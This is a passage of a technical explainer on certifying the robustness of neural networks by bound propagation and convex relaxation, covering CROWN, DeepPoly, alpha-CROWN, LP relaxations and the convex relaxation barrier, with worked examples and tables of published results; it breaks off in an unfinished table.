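The ℓq norm is the dual norm of ℓp, and it measures how much the linear function can change per unit change in the input. For an ℓ∞ region it is the sum of the absolute coefficients, since every coordinate can move by ε in the harmful direction. For an ℓ2 region it is the Euclidean length of w, since the worst change points directly against w. For an ℓ1 region, which limits the total change over all coordinates, it is the largest absolute coefficient, since the worst change alters only the coordinate with that coefficient.

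Finding the input that minimises the linear bound takes almost no extra computation. If the input region is a box, each coordinate takes its lower end when its coefficient is positive and its upper end when it is negative. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, run the network on this input to check for a real violation. If there is none, they use it to find the neurons whose bounding lines are too loose at that point.

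In the small network, both hidden neurons have bounds [−2, 2], so the upper line is ½z + 1. For the upper bound on y = a1 + a2, both coefficients are +1 and both neurons take their upper lines:

y ≤ ½·z1 + ½·z2 + 2 = ½(x1 + x2) + ½(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

For the lower bound, both take their lower lines. If they share the same α,

y ≥ α·z1 + α·z2 = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

With α = 0 this gives the exact minimum, 0. With α = ½ it gives −1, the same as the zonotope, and with α = 1 it gives −2. In general the bound is −2 times the larger slope, so using different slopes doesn't help.

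The upper bound doesn't involve α at all, so it stays at 3 and "y is at most 2.5" remains unknown.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use the same two neurons as the first half of a larger example. They add a second hidden layer with pre-activations s = a1 + a2 and t = a1 − a2, and two outputs:

o1 = ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) + 1, o2 = ReLU(t).

The property to verify is o1 > o2. Back-substitution gives [1, 5.5] for o1 and [0, 2] for o2, and from these ranges alone o1 − o2 could be as low as −1. If the backward pass starts from o1 − o2 instead, ReLU(t) cancels in the first step, leaving ReLU(s) + 1. This is at least 1, so the property holds.

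### Why every hidden layer needs its own bounds

The lines for a neuron depend on l and u, so the verifier needs valid bounds on every hidden pre-activation before it can bound the margin. In the first layer, each pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so the dual-norm formula gives its exact range. For the second layer, the verifier treats each pre-activation as the output and runs the backward pass through the first layer, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. These bounds determine the lines for the second layer, and the verifier can then move on to the third.

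In the larger example, this gives s between 0 and 3 and t between −2 and 2. The neuron with pre-activation s is therefore stable and needs no approximation, while the neuron with pre-activation t is unstable. Using only the ranges of a1 and a2, which are both [0, 2], would give the looser bound s ≤ 4.

Most of the computation goes into these intermediate bounds. Suppose a network has m layers of n neurons each. One backward pass from a neuron in layer k multiplies a vector by about k matrices of size n × n, which takes about kn² operations. The passes for all n neurons in that layer take about kn³ operations, and the total over all layers grows as m²n³. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) give the same growth rate for their verifier CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the number of operations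 by about four, and doubling the width by about eight. The final pass for a single margin takes only about mn² operations.

Measured times can grow more slowly than the formula suggests. According to the formula, CROWN should take about six times as long on six layers of 2,048 neurons as on seven layers of 1,024. On CIFAR10 classifiers of these sizes, Zhang and colleagues' average time for ℓ∞ regions was only three times as long on the wider network.

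DeepPoly, the verifier by Singh and colleagues, can save some of this work by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the stored intervals there, or by running the full substitution for only some neurons. GPUPoly, a version for graphics processors, combines back-substitution with interval analysis. The slides *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describe it as no less precise than DeepPoly and significantly faster on most networks. Networks trained with projected gradient descent are an exception, probably because intervals are too loose on them to replace much of the back-substitution.

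Loose intermediate bounds increase the gap between the upper line and the ReLU. This gap is greatest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l), so widening the bounds from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4] raises the maximum gap from 1 to 2. Loose bounds can also make a neuron look unstable when z never changes sign in the region. Both effects loosen the bounds on the next layer, and through them the bounds on later layers.

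Even exact bounds on each neuron lose information, because together they form a box. The lines must be valid everywhere in that box, including at combinations of values that the network never produces. In the small network, the two upper lines must add up to at least 4 at the corner z1 = z2 = 2, which no input produces.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call this geometric loss and find it especially harmful for ℓ2 regions. The corner of a box around an n-dimensional ball is √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times when n = 784. SDP-CROWN, a later method that borrows from semidefinite relaxation, reduces this loss by adding an ellipsoid to the box.

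### How Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly reached the same procedure

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derived Fast-Lin, the first of the three methods, directly from a pair of parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). Because the slopes are equal, the sign of a coefficient affects only the constant term, so the upper and lower bounds share the same matrix of coefficients. A DeepZ noise symbol likewise shifts a neuron up or down by a fixed amount without changing the slope. The two methods therefore give the same bounds in exact arithmetic, which explains why DeepZ matched Fast-Lin's precision in the experiments described earlier.

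Wong and Kolter had arrived at the same computation through optimisation. They replaced each ReLU with linear constraints, which turns verification into a linear program, and then took the program's dual. This is a second optimisation problem in which any permitted values of the variables give a valid bound on the linear program's optimum. For one choice of these values, their algorithm computes the layer bounds exactly as Fast-Lin does. Weng and colleagues call the agreement a coincidence, since they had chosen their lines for speed and Wong and Kolter had a different justification.

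CROWN drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. For each unstable neuron, it sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is

½·α·l² + ½·(1 − α)·u².

The area is linear in the slope α, so either α = 0 or α = 1 always minimizes it. Fast-Lin uses a slope strictly between 0 and 1, so its area is never smaller than the area at the better of these two values. But CROWN needs separate coefficients for its upper and lower bounds, which roughly doubles the running time.

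DeepPoly came from abstract interpretation. For each variable, its abstract element stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier variables, along with two numbers that bound the variable's range. The tightest convex shape around an unstable ReLU is the triangle that star sets use, which has two lower sides. Singh and colleagues rejected the triangle because an expression containing p neurons with positive coefficients, each with two possible lower bounds, would allow 2ᵖ different substitutions. They therefore keep only the lower bound that leaves the smaller area, which is the same rule CROWN uses for a different reason.

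The published rules differ when u = |l|, where the two areas are equal. In that case DeepPoly uses α = 0 and CROWN uses α = 1. Both neurons in the small network have u = |l|, so DeepPoly proves 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, while CROWN proves only −2 ≤ y ≤ 3. Such ties are rare in trained networks, but the example shows that an arbitrary choice of α can greatly affect the bounds.

The more important differences are in what the programs were built to do. CROWN handles any ℓp region and several activation functions, and searches for the largest radius it can certify. DeepPoly checks fixed regions, mainly boxes, and supports convolutional networks and max pooling. Singh and colleagues also used it to prove robustness to rotations, by splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces and verifying each. DeepPoly accounts for rounding in floating-point arithmetic. Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin does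 not, so it can miss real violations.

### Optimising the lower slopes

As with DeepZ, choosing a slope by area ignores the property to be proved. The capped version of the small network, y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), shows how this can go wrong. With DeepPoly's bounds 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, the pre-activation r = 2 − y lies between −1 and 2. For an upper bound on y′, the coefficient of ReLU(r) is −1, so the backward pass uses the lower line αr:

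y′ ≤ 2 − α(2 − y) ≤ 2 − 2α + α(x1 + 2) = 2 + α·x1 ≤ 2 + α.

Since 2 is greater than 1, both CROWN and DeepPoly set α = 1 and obtain an upper bound of 3. Setting α = 0 would give the exact maximum of 2. Plain interval analysis also gives 2, so on this network the choice of one slope makes CROWN and DeepPoly produce a looser bound than the simplest method.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as variables and optimise them. Researchers now call this method α-CROWN. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that the backward pass produces, the goal is

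max over α of ( min over x of L(x, α) ), with every α between 0 and 1.

The inner minimum has the closed form given above, so software can differentiate it with respect to every slope, in the same way that it computes gradients for training. The verifier takes a step that raises the bound, moves any slope that has left the range back to 0 or 1, and repeats. (In the paper's own formula the outer operation is a minimum, which must be a misprint, since it would select the worst slopes. Chiu and colleagues write it as a maximum.)

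Because every α in the range gives a sound bound, the verifier can stop after any step and keep the best bound found so far. In the capped network, it tries to reduce the upper bound 2 + α. Starting from α = 1 and lowering it by 0.2 at each step gives bounds of 3, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4, so three steps prove the property "y′ is at most 2.5" without reaching the optimum. In a deep network, gradient steps are not guaranteed to find the best slopes, but the bound is still sound when they don't, only looser.

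Xu and colleagues explain that the slopes correspond to the dual variables of the linear program, so with the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same final bound as solving the program exactly. The intermediate bounds also depend on the slopes, because they come from backward passes that use lower lines. α-CROWN optimises the intermediate bounds together with the final bound, and can therefore give a tighter bound than a linear program whose intermediate bounds are fixed in advance.

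Each optimization step has to compute the bounds again and differentiate through the computation. But the operations are mostly matrix products, which a graphics processor can run for many neurons and subproblems at once, while general linear programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel. This made the method attractive for branch and bound, and β-CROWN later extended it to handle the constraints that splitting adds.

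### Other nonlinear functions and other architectures

The two lines are the only part of the backward pass specific to ReLU. The pass works for any function of one variable, provided that the verifier can find one line above the function and another below it between l and u.

For sigmoid, tanh and arctan, CROWN uses the fact that each curve is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the input bounds l and u are both positive, the chord between the endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. If both are negative, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If l < 0 < u, CROWN draws the upper line from the left endpoint so that it is tangent to the curve at some point d ≥ 0, and finds d by binary search. If d would lie beyond u, CROWN uses the chord as the upper line instead. It constructs the lower line the same way, starting from the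 right endpoint.

When l < 0 < u, DeepPoly uses the simpler DeepZ rule, with both lines at the smaller of the two endpoint slopes. The two upper lines for a sigmoid on [−2, 2] have these heights:

| | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| CROWN upper line | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.935 |
| DeepPoly upper line | 0.461 | 0.671 | 0.881 |

CROWN's line is much closer to the curve over most of the interval, but DeepPoly's is exact at the right end. Either line can give the better final bound, depending on which inputs determine that bound, as with the choice of slope for ReLU.

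For max pooling, DeepPoly sets the output equal to one of the inputs if that input's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others. Otherwise, it bounds the output from below by the input with the largest lower bound and from above by a constant, the largest upper bound of any input.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose p lies in [l_p, u_p] and q lies in [l_q, u_q]. The products (p − l_p)(q − l_q) and (p − l_p)(u_q − q) can't be negative, and multiplying them out gives

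p·q ≥ l_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·l_q,

p·q ≤ u_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·u_q.

Both right-hand sides are linear in p and q, so the backward pass can use them.

The softmax function turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each score, adds up the exponentials, and multiplies each one by the reciprocal of the sum. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are both convex, so a chord bounds each from above and any tangent bounds it from below. The multiplication needs the inequalities for products. Attention layers need them again because they multiply each weight by another value that depends on the input. Every step adds a gap, so bounds on softmax can quickly become loose when the scores have wide ranges.

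The library auto_LiRPA applies this idea to any network that can be written as a computation graph, a diagram of operations joined by the values that pass between them. Each type of operation needs one rule, which converts the coefficients on the operation's output into coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. The program visits the operations in reverse order. If a value feeds several operations, the program adds the coefficients that come back from each.

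In the small network, for example, the input x2 feeds both hidden neurons. In the upper bound it receives the coefficients +½ from one and −½ from the other, which cancel, so x2 drops out of the bound. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are handled the same way. Xu and colleagues note that the generalised method also covers transformers and DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. Having a rule for every operation makes it possible to compute bounds, but they may still be too loose to prove anything.

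### Published bounds and run times

The early papers measured quality by the certified radius, the largest ε for which the method proves that no input within distance ε changes class. The intermediate bounds also depend on ε, so the final bound isn't a simple function of it. Fast-Lin and CROWN therefore find the radius by binary search and recompute all the bounds at each trial value.

In the small network, if each input ranges over [−ε, ε], the upper bound on y is 3ε and the true maximum is 2ε. For the property "y is at most 2.5", the certified radius is therefore about 0.83, while the true radius is 1.25.

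The table gives ℓ∞ radii from the papers by Weng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, averaged over 100 test images with a randomly chosen wrong class for each. The layer counts include the output layer. For the two smallest networks, the last column gives the exact radius, computed with Reluplex. For the others, it gives the size of the changes that an attack found.

| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Linear program | Exact radius or attack |
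|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.0309 | – | 0.0319 | 0.0777 (exact) |
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.0229 | – | 0.0246 | 0.0682 (exact) |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | – | 0.0339 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 0.0243 | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | – | 0.130 |
| CIFAR10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | – | 0.022 |
| CIFAR10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | – | 0.019 |

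CROWN's radii are 16% to 27% larger than Fast-Lin's, a useful gain from changing only the lower slopes. But depth has a far larger effect. For the MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the attack succeeds with changes of about the same size at every depth, while Fast-Lin's radius falls from about a quarter of that size with two layers to about a sixteenth with four. The attack may miss smaller changes that would also succeed, so some of this difference could be real fragility, but most of it is probably due to accumulated looseness in the intermediate bounds.

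The CIFAR10 radii are too small to be useful in practice. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0017 is less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, so the certified region contains no other image that an 8-bit file can store.

The certified radius also depends heavily on how the network was trained. For a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the radius certified by Fast-Lin rose from 0.022 to 0.173 when the network had been trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3.

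The true robustness radius is also hard to approximate. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always certify an ℓ1 radius within a factor of roughly ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons.

The methods are fast, however. On a single CPU core, Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image on the two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, compared with 20.8 seconds for the linear program. With three layers, the times were 1.1 and 52.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on one thread of a 2.0 GHz Intel Skylake processor. It took 3.6 seconds per image on the four-layer MNIST network and 17 seconds on the seven-layer CIFAR10 network, compared with 1.5 and 9 seconds for Fast-Lin on the same machine. On the six-layer CIFAR10 network, CROWN took 49 seconds.

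CROWN took about 20% to 30% longer on networks with tanh, sigmoid or arctan activations than on ReLU networks of the same size. The certified radii were also smaller, but these are different trained networks, so the smaller radii are only weak evidence about the quality of the bounding lines.

Xu and colleagues used α-CROWN in a complete verifier based on branch and bound. They report that, on one GPU, it was around 30 times as fast as a basic version that solves linear programs, and up to three times as fast as the best complete verifiers of the time. Some of this speedup comes from processing many subproblems in parallel, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of better slopes.

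On the three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified a larger radius than the linear program. This is possible because the linear program presumably didn't use linear programming for the intermediate bounds, as the version for the two smallest networks did. Better intermediate bounds can evidently increase the certified radius more than an exact solution at the last layer does.

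For the ℓ∞ regions that most benchmarks use, solving the linear program for every neuron on the two smallest networks raised the radius by only 3% and 7% over Fast-Lin's, while the exact radii are 2.5 and 3 times as large as Fast-Lin's. Nearly all of the shortfall on these networks therefore comes from replacing each ReLU with linear constraints rather than from solving the resulting problem approximately. For ℓ2 regions, solving the program mattered more and raised the radius by about half.

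## Solving the linear program, and why single-neuron bounds stop there

Back-substitution uses one lower line for each unstable neuron, but a linear program can use both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z for every neuron at once. A solver finds the worst point that satisfies all the constraints. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built such a program to speed up a complete verifier. Its constraints for each unstable neuron form the same triangle that star sets use, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation.

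### The program in full

Number the hidden layers 1 to k, write a_0 for the input x, and suppose that valid bounds l and u are available for every pre-activation. The variables are the input x and the values z and a of every hidden neuron. To verify a margin, the program minimises c·a_k + d subject to

x₀ − ε ≤ x ≤ x₀ + ε,

z_i = W_i·a_(i−1) + b_i for every hidden layer i,

a = z for every active neuron and a = 0 for every inactive one,

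a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every unstable neuron.

The values the network computes satisfy all of these constraints, so the program's minimum can't exceed the true minimum margin. Only the last line is inexact. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, the smallest convex set that contains the graph, so no convex constraint on z and a alone could exclude more without excluding part of the graph.

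For the upper bound in the small network, the program maximises a1 + a2. The two upper lines again give a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, and the program reaches 3 at x = (1, 0). There z1 = z2 = 1, and the triangle allows each neuron to output up to 1.5, while the real neurons output 1 each and the network outputs 2. Every other point on the edge x1 = 1 also reaches 3. At (1, 1), for example, the program correctly sets a1 to 2 but sets a2 to 1 instead of 0. The program's minimum is 0, so its range is [0, 3], the same as DeepPoly's. The result for "y is at most 2.5" therefore remains unknown.

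Ehlers also handles max pooling. If d is the largest of c1, …, ck and each c_i has lower bound l_i, the constraints are d ≥ c_i for every i, and

d ≤ c1 + … + ck − (l1 + … + lk) + max l_i.

Ehlers describes these as the tightest possible linear constraints, which is true only if the inputs have no upper bounds. For example, with two inputs in [0, 1], the constraints allow d = 2 at c1 = c2 = 1.

Ehlers computes initial bounds l and u by interval arithmetic, then minimises and maximises each neuron's value subject to the program's constraints, rebuilds the triangles from the new bounds, and repeats. Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron.

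### Multipliers that certify a bound

The bound of 3 has a short proof that anyone can check without a solver. Multiply each constraint below by the number beside it and add the results:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| a1 ≤ ½·z1 + 1 | 1 |
| a2 ≤ ½·z2 + 1 | 1 |
| z1 = x1 + x2 | ½ |
| z2 = x1 − x2 | ½ |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 |

Everything except a1 + a2 ≤ 3 cancels. Multipliers must be nonnegative for inequalities but can have either sign for equations. Any multipliers that follow these rules and leave only the output on the left give an upper bound on it. The dual program is the problem of finding the multipliers that give the lowest such bound, which for linear programs equals the optimum of the original program.

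In a deeper network, the same calculation works backwards through the layers. Suppose we want a lower bound, and the expression so far contains a term g·a for an unstable neuron. Let s = u/(u − l), and give the constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ s(z − l) the multipliers μ, τ and λ. Adding them gives

(μ + τ − λ)·a ≥ τ·z − λ·s·(z − l),

which bounds g·a if μ + τ − λ = g. It never helps to combine the upper line with a lower one. The upper line is at least as high as both lower lines between l and u, so reducing the two multipliers equally can only improve the bound. If g is positive, then λ = 0, and we can write τ as αg for some α between 0 and 1:

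g·a ≥ α·g·z.

If g is negative, only the upper line remains:

g·a ≥ g·s·(z − l).

The backward pass makes these same substitutions, so it computes a valid point of the dual program, and only the slopes α remain to be chosen. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derived this form of the dual and observed that it looks almost like the network that computes gradients during training. They set every α to u/(u − l), as Fast-Lin does. The resulting bound is still valid, though it may be looser than the program's optimum.

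The best slope for the lower line can lie strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the minimum of ReLU(x) − ½x on [−1, 1] is 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with the lower line αx gives the bound −|α − ½|. CROWN and DeepPoly choose α from 0 and 1, and both values give −½. The linear program gives 0, as does α = ½.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, apply multipliers to the network's own equations, before relaxing anything. In the small network, for any number t,

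y = [ReLU(z1) − t·z1] + [ReLU(z2) − t·z2] + 2t·x1,

because z1 + z2 = 2·x1. Now forget the connection between z and x, and maximise the three terms separately, with z1 and z2 in [−2, 2] and x1 in [−1, 1]. For t between 0 and ½, each bracket is at most 2 − 2t and the last term is at most 2t, so

y ≤ 4 − 2t.

At t = 0 this is the interval bound of 4, and at t = ½ it is the linear program's bound of 3. Larger values of t give 6t, which is looser but still valid. To prove that y is at most 3.5, a verifier could stop at t = ¼.

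Dvijotham and colleagues prove that every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound and that finding the best ones is an unconstrained convex problem. For ReLU networks, this problem is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers' program. Since each neuron contributes a separate one-variable maximisation, the method also works for sigmoid and tanh. It can also handle unusual input regions, such as the set of images that differ from the original in at most a given number of pixels. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) divides the problem differently and proves that, for any dual solution of Dvijotham and colleagues, its bound is at least as tight.

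A solver that works on the original program can't stop early in the same way. The point x = (0, 0) with a1 = a2 = 0 satisfies every constraint and has value 0, but that value is not an upper bound on the output. The direction of a dual certificate also needs checking, because conventions can be confusing. Liu and colleagues write the dual as an upper bound and call the problem "satisfiable" when the bound is below zero, by which they mean that the property holds. This is the reverse of "sat" from a constraint solver.

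### The gap that remains at the optimum

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether solving the linear program exactly proves much more than the fast methods that approximate it. Their framework replaces each activation a = σ(z) with two bounds, a convex function below σ and a concave function above it, both valid for l ≤ z ≤ u. For ReLU, the tightest such pair gives the triangle relaxation.

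Salman and colleagues prove two theorems about this framework. The first is that, under mild conditions, the dual of the relaxed program has the same optimum as the program itself. The second is that the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem, which Dvijotham and colleagues use, has the same optimum as the tightest relaxation in the framework. The second theorem requires that no pre-activation feed two activation functions in the same layer, which is true of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over separate patches. Neither dual can therefore give a tighter bound than the tightest relaxation, a limit Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier.

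*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* measures the barrier by comparing three computations. LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's closed formula throughout. LP-LAST uses the formula for the hidden neurons but solves the linear program exactly for the margins. LP-ALL solves it exactly for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then for the margins. The later α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than LP-LAST, but not than LP-ALL, which already has the tightest bounds that the triangle relaxation allows at every layer.

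LP-ALL is far too slow for routine use. Salman and colleagues estimate that ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons require solving about 100,000 linear programs, which would take 11 days on one machine at 10 seconds each. For their experiments, they ran around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, using more than 22 CPU-years.

The first experiment measured robust error, the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies after some change within the radius. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and the images that a verifier fails to certify give an upper bound. Mixed-integer programming, an exact method, gave a second pair of bounds with a one-hour time limit.

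| Hidden layers and training | ℓ∞ radius | Attack | Exact method | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100, ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| 2 × 100, adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| 1 × 500, adversarial examples | 0.1 | 11.5% | 14.4% to 30.8% | 60.1% | 67.5% |
| 2 × 100, Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

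In the second row, solving the linear program to optimality raises the share of certified images from 28.7% to 38.4%. But the exact method shows that the robust error is at most 34.4%, so at least 27% of the test images are robust and the linear program can't certify them. This figure doesn't depend on the strength of the attack, because the exact method proved those images robust. For networks trained to minimise Wong and Kolter's bound, the gap almost disappeared.

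The second experiment searched for the largest certified radius on ten images per network, including convolutional networks and networks with nine hidden layers. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's radius was typically 1.5 to 5 times LP-ALL's. On CIFAR10, the median ratios were about 1.3 to 2.1. For the adversarially trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, the average radius was 0.021 for LP-GREEDY, 0.029 for LP-ALL and 0.129 for the attack.

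These radii are weaker evidence than the error rates because they come from only ten images. Some of the gap between LP-ALL and the attack may also come from violations that the attack missed. The searches with LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius, so the smallest reported gains are within the search error.

### Which methods the barrier covers

The barrier limits every method that meets three conditions:

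- It uses an interval for each pre-activation that is valid over the whole input region, and derives it with the same kind of relaxation.
- It relaxes each activation function separately, as a function of its own pre-activation.
- It bounds the output with the resulting convex program or its dual, whether exactly or approximately.

Interval propagation, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, Neurify, CROWN, DeepPoly and the methods of Wong and Kolter and of Dvijotham and colleagues all meet these conditions, as does α-CROWN when used without splitting. The barrier doesn't apply to exact verifiers, incomplete verifiers that split the problem into cases, semidefinite relaxation (which uses quadratic constraints), methods that bound how fast the output can change, or randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold with high probability. Salman and colleagues point out that a method outside the barrier isn't necessarily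 better. Semidefinite relaxation, for example, can be looser than the triangle relaxation when a layer has only one neuron.

Ehlers' original procedure doesn't meet the first condition because it adds the negation of the property to the linear program before tightening the neuron bounds. The new bounds therefore need to hold only for inputs that violate the property.

Suppose that some input of the small network gives y ≥ 2.5. Since the program implies y ≤ x1 + 2, this input has x1 ≥ 0.5, and therefore neither z1 nor z2 can be below −0.5. With bounds [−0.5, 2], the upper line becomes 0.8·z + 0.4, and

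y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the property holds. The proof uses only triangles, although the ordinary program can't prove an upper bound below 3. Repeating the argument proves any threshold above 2. A drawback is that the tightened bounds apply to only one property, so a ten-class classifier would need a separate set for each of the nine wrong classes.

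### Constraints on several neurons

The small network's gap comes from relaxing the neurons separately. Each neuron can output 1.5 for some input, but they can't both do so for the same input.

A joint constraint can exclude this combination. In the zonotope analysis, the pair (z1, z2) covered exactly the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. If both neurons are active, a1 + a2 = z1 + z2 ≤ 2. If only one is active, the sum equals that neuron's pre-activation, which is at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. Hence

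a1 + a2 ≤ 2

holds in every case. Adding this one inequality to the program lowers its optimum from 3 to the true maximum of 2.

The verifier kPoly, which Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced in 2019, automates this argument for groups of k neurons in a layer. It bounds combinations of their pre-activations, splits the resulting region by the signs of the pre-activations, and computes the convex hull of all the parts together. A group of k unstable neurons can have 2ᵏ parts, so k must stay small. The number of groups also grows quickly with k. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. PRIMA, from 2022, can handle more groups because it computes the hulls approximately, which is sound as long as each approximate hull contains the exact one. It also extends the method to sigmoid and tanh.

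GCP-CROWN, also from 2022, takes its constraints from a mixed-integer solver. Such solvers generate cutting planes, inequalities that every real solution satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier and optimises the multipliers together with the slopes, so that bound propagation can use the cuts without solving a linear program. For the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 2 with a multiplier θ between 0 and 1,

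y ≤ 2θ + (1 − θ)(a1 + a2) ≤ 2θ + (1 − θ)·3 = 3 − θ.

With θ = ½ this proves that y is at most 2.5, and with θ = 1 it gives the exact maximum. A poor multiplier, like a poor slope, loosens the bound but can't make it false. Finding useful cuts takes most of the extra computation.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

It is also possible to pass the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. In 2020, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relaxed the ReLU as a function of all the values that enter its weighted sum. The triangle keeps only the sum itself. For the first neuron of the small network, a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), their relaxation adds

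a1 ≤ 1 + x1 and a1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The second of these is valid because x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1, so that neither x1 + x2 nor 0 can exceed 1 + x2. For the second neuron, the same reasoning gives a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives

a1 + a2 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2,

which is again exact. The triangle can't provide these inequalities because, once it has replaced x1 and x2 by their sum, it can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1).

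A neuron with two inputs has two new inequalities, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For d inputs with nonzero weights, it can reach ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ items from d, which is 1,260 for ten inputs. A verifier doesn't have to list them all. An algorithm by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues takes a point from the current relaxation and finds the inequality that the point violates most, if it violates any, in time proportional to the number of inputs.

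Two verifiers use this algorithm. OptC2V solves the ordinary linear program, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V runs a DeepPoly-style backward pass, reconstructs the values of the hidden neurons at the worst point, replaces the upper lines that a new inequality improves on, and runs the pass once more. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, with the average time per image in brackets. The last row counts the images on which an attack failed, which is an upper limit for any verifier.

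| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100 | MNIST, 9 × 200 | MNIST, large convolutional | CIFAR10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Linear program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
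| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

The linear program in this table is solved for every neuron, so its results represent the barrier. FastC2V verified more images than the linear program on three of the four networks, in less time. OptC2V and kPoly each verified more than twice as many as the linear program on the 6 × 100 network, but about half of the images that the attack failed to break remained unverified. The kPoly counts come from its original paper, which reports average times between 40 seconds and 8 minutes on different hardware. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining OptC2V and kPoly, which use different information, since only kPoly handles several neurons of a layer together.

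### Choosing a few neurons for joint constraints

Most joint constraints may have little effect on the output, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, build them for only two or three neurons of one layer at a time. Their method starts with DeepPoly bounds and scores the unstable neurons with a heuristic adapted from the one branch-and-bound verifiers use to choose which neuron to split. For d chosen neurons, it considers the 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 sums and differences with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them nonzero. That gives 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method bounds each sum or difference separately for every combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the weakest bound, which is valid for every combination.

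Shmuel and Katz added the method to the complete verifier Marabou, where it replaces only the first round of bounds before splitting begins. They compared it with DeepPoly and with a version that builds joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons. The test used 344 robustness queries on small fully connected MNIST networks, each limited to 235 minutes.

| First round of bounds | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
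|---|---|---|
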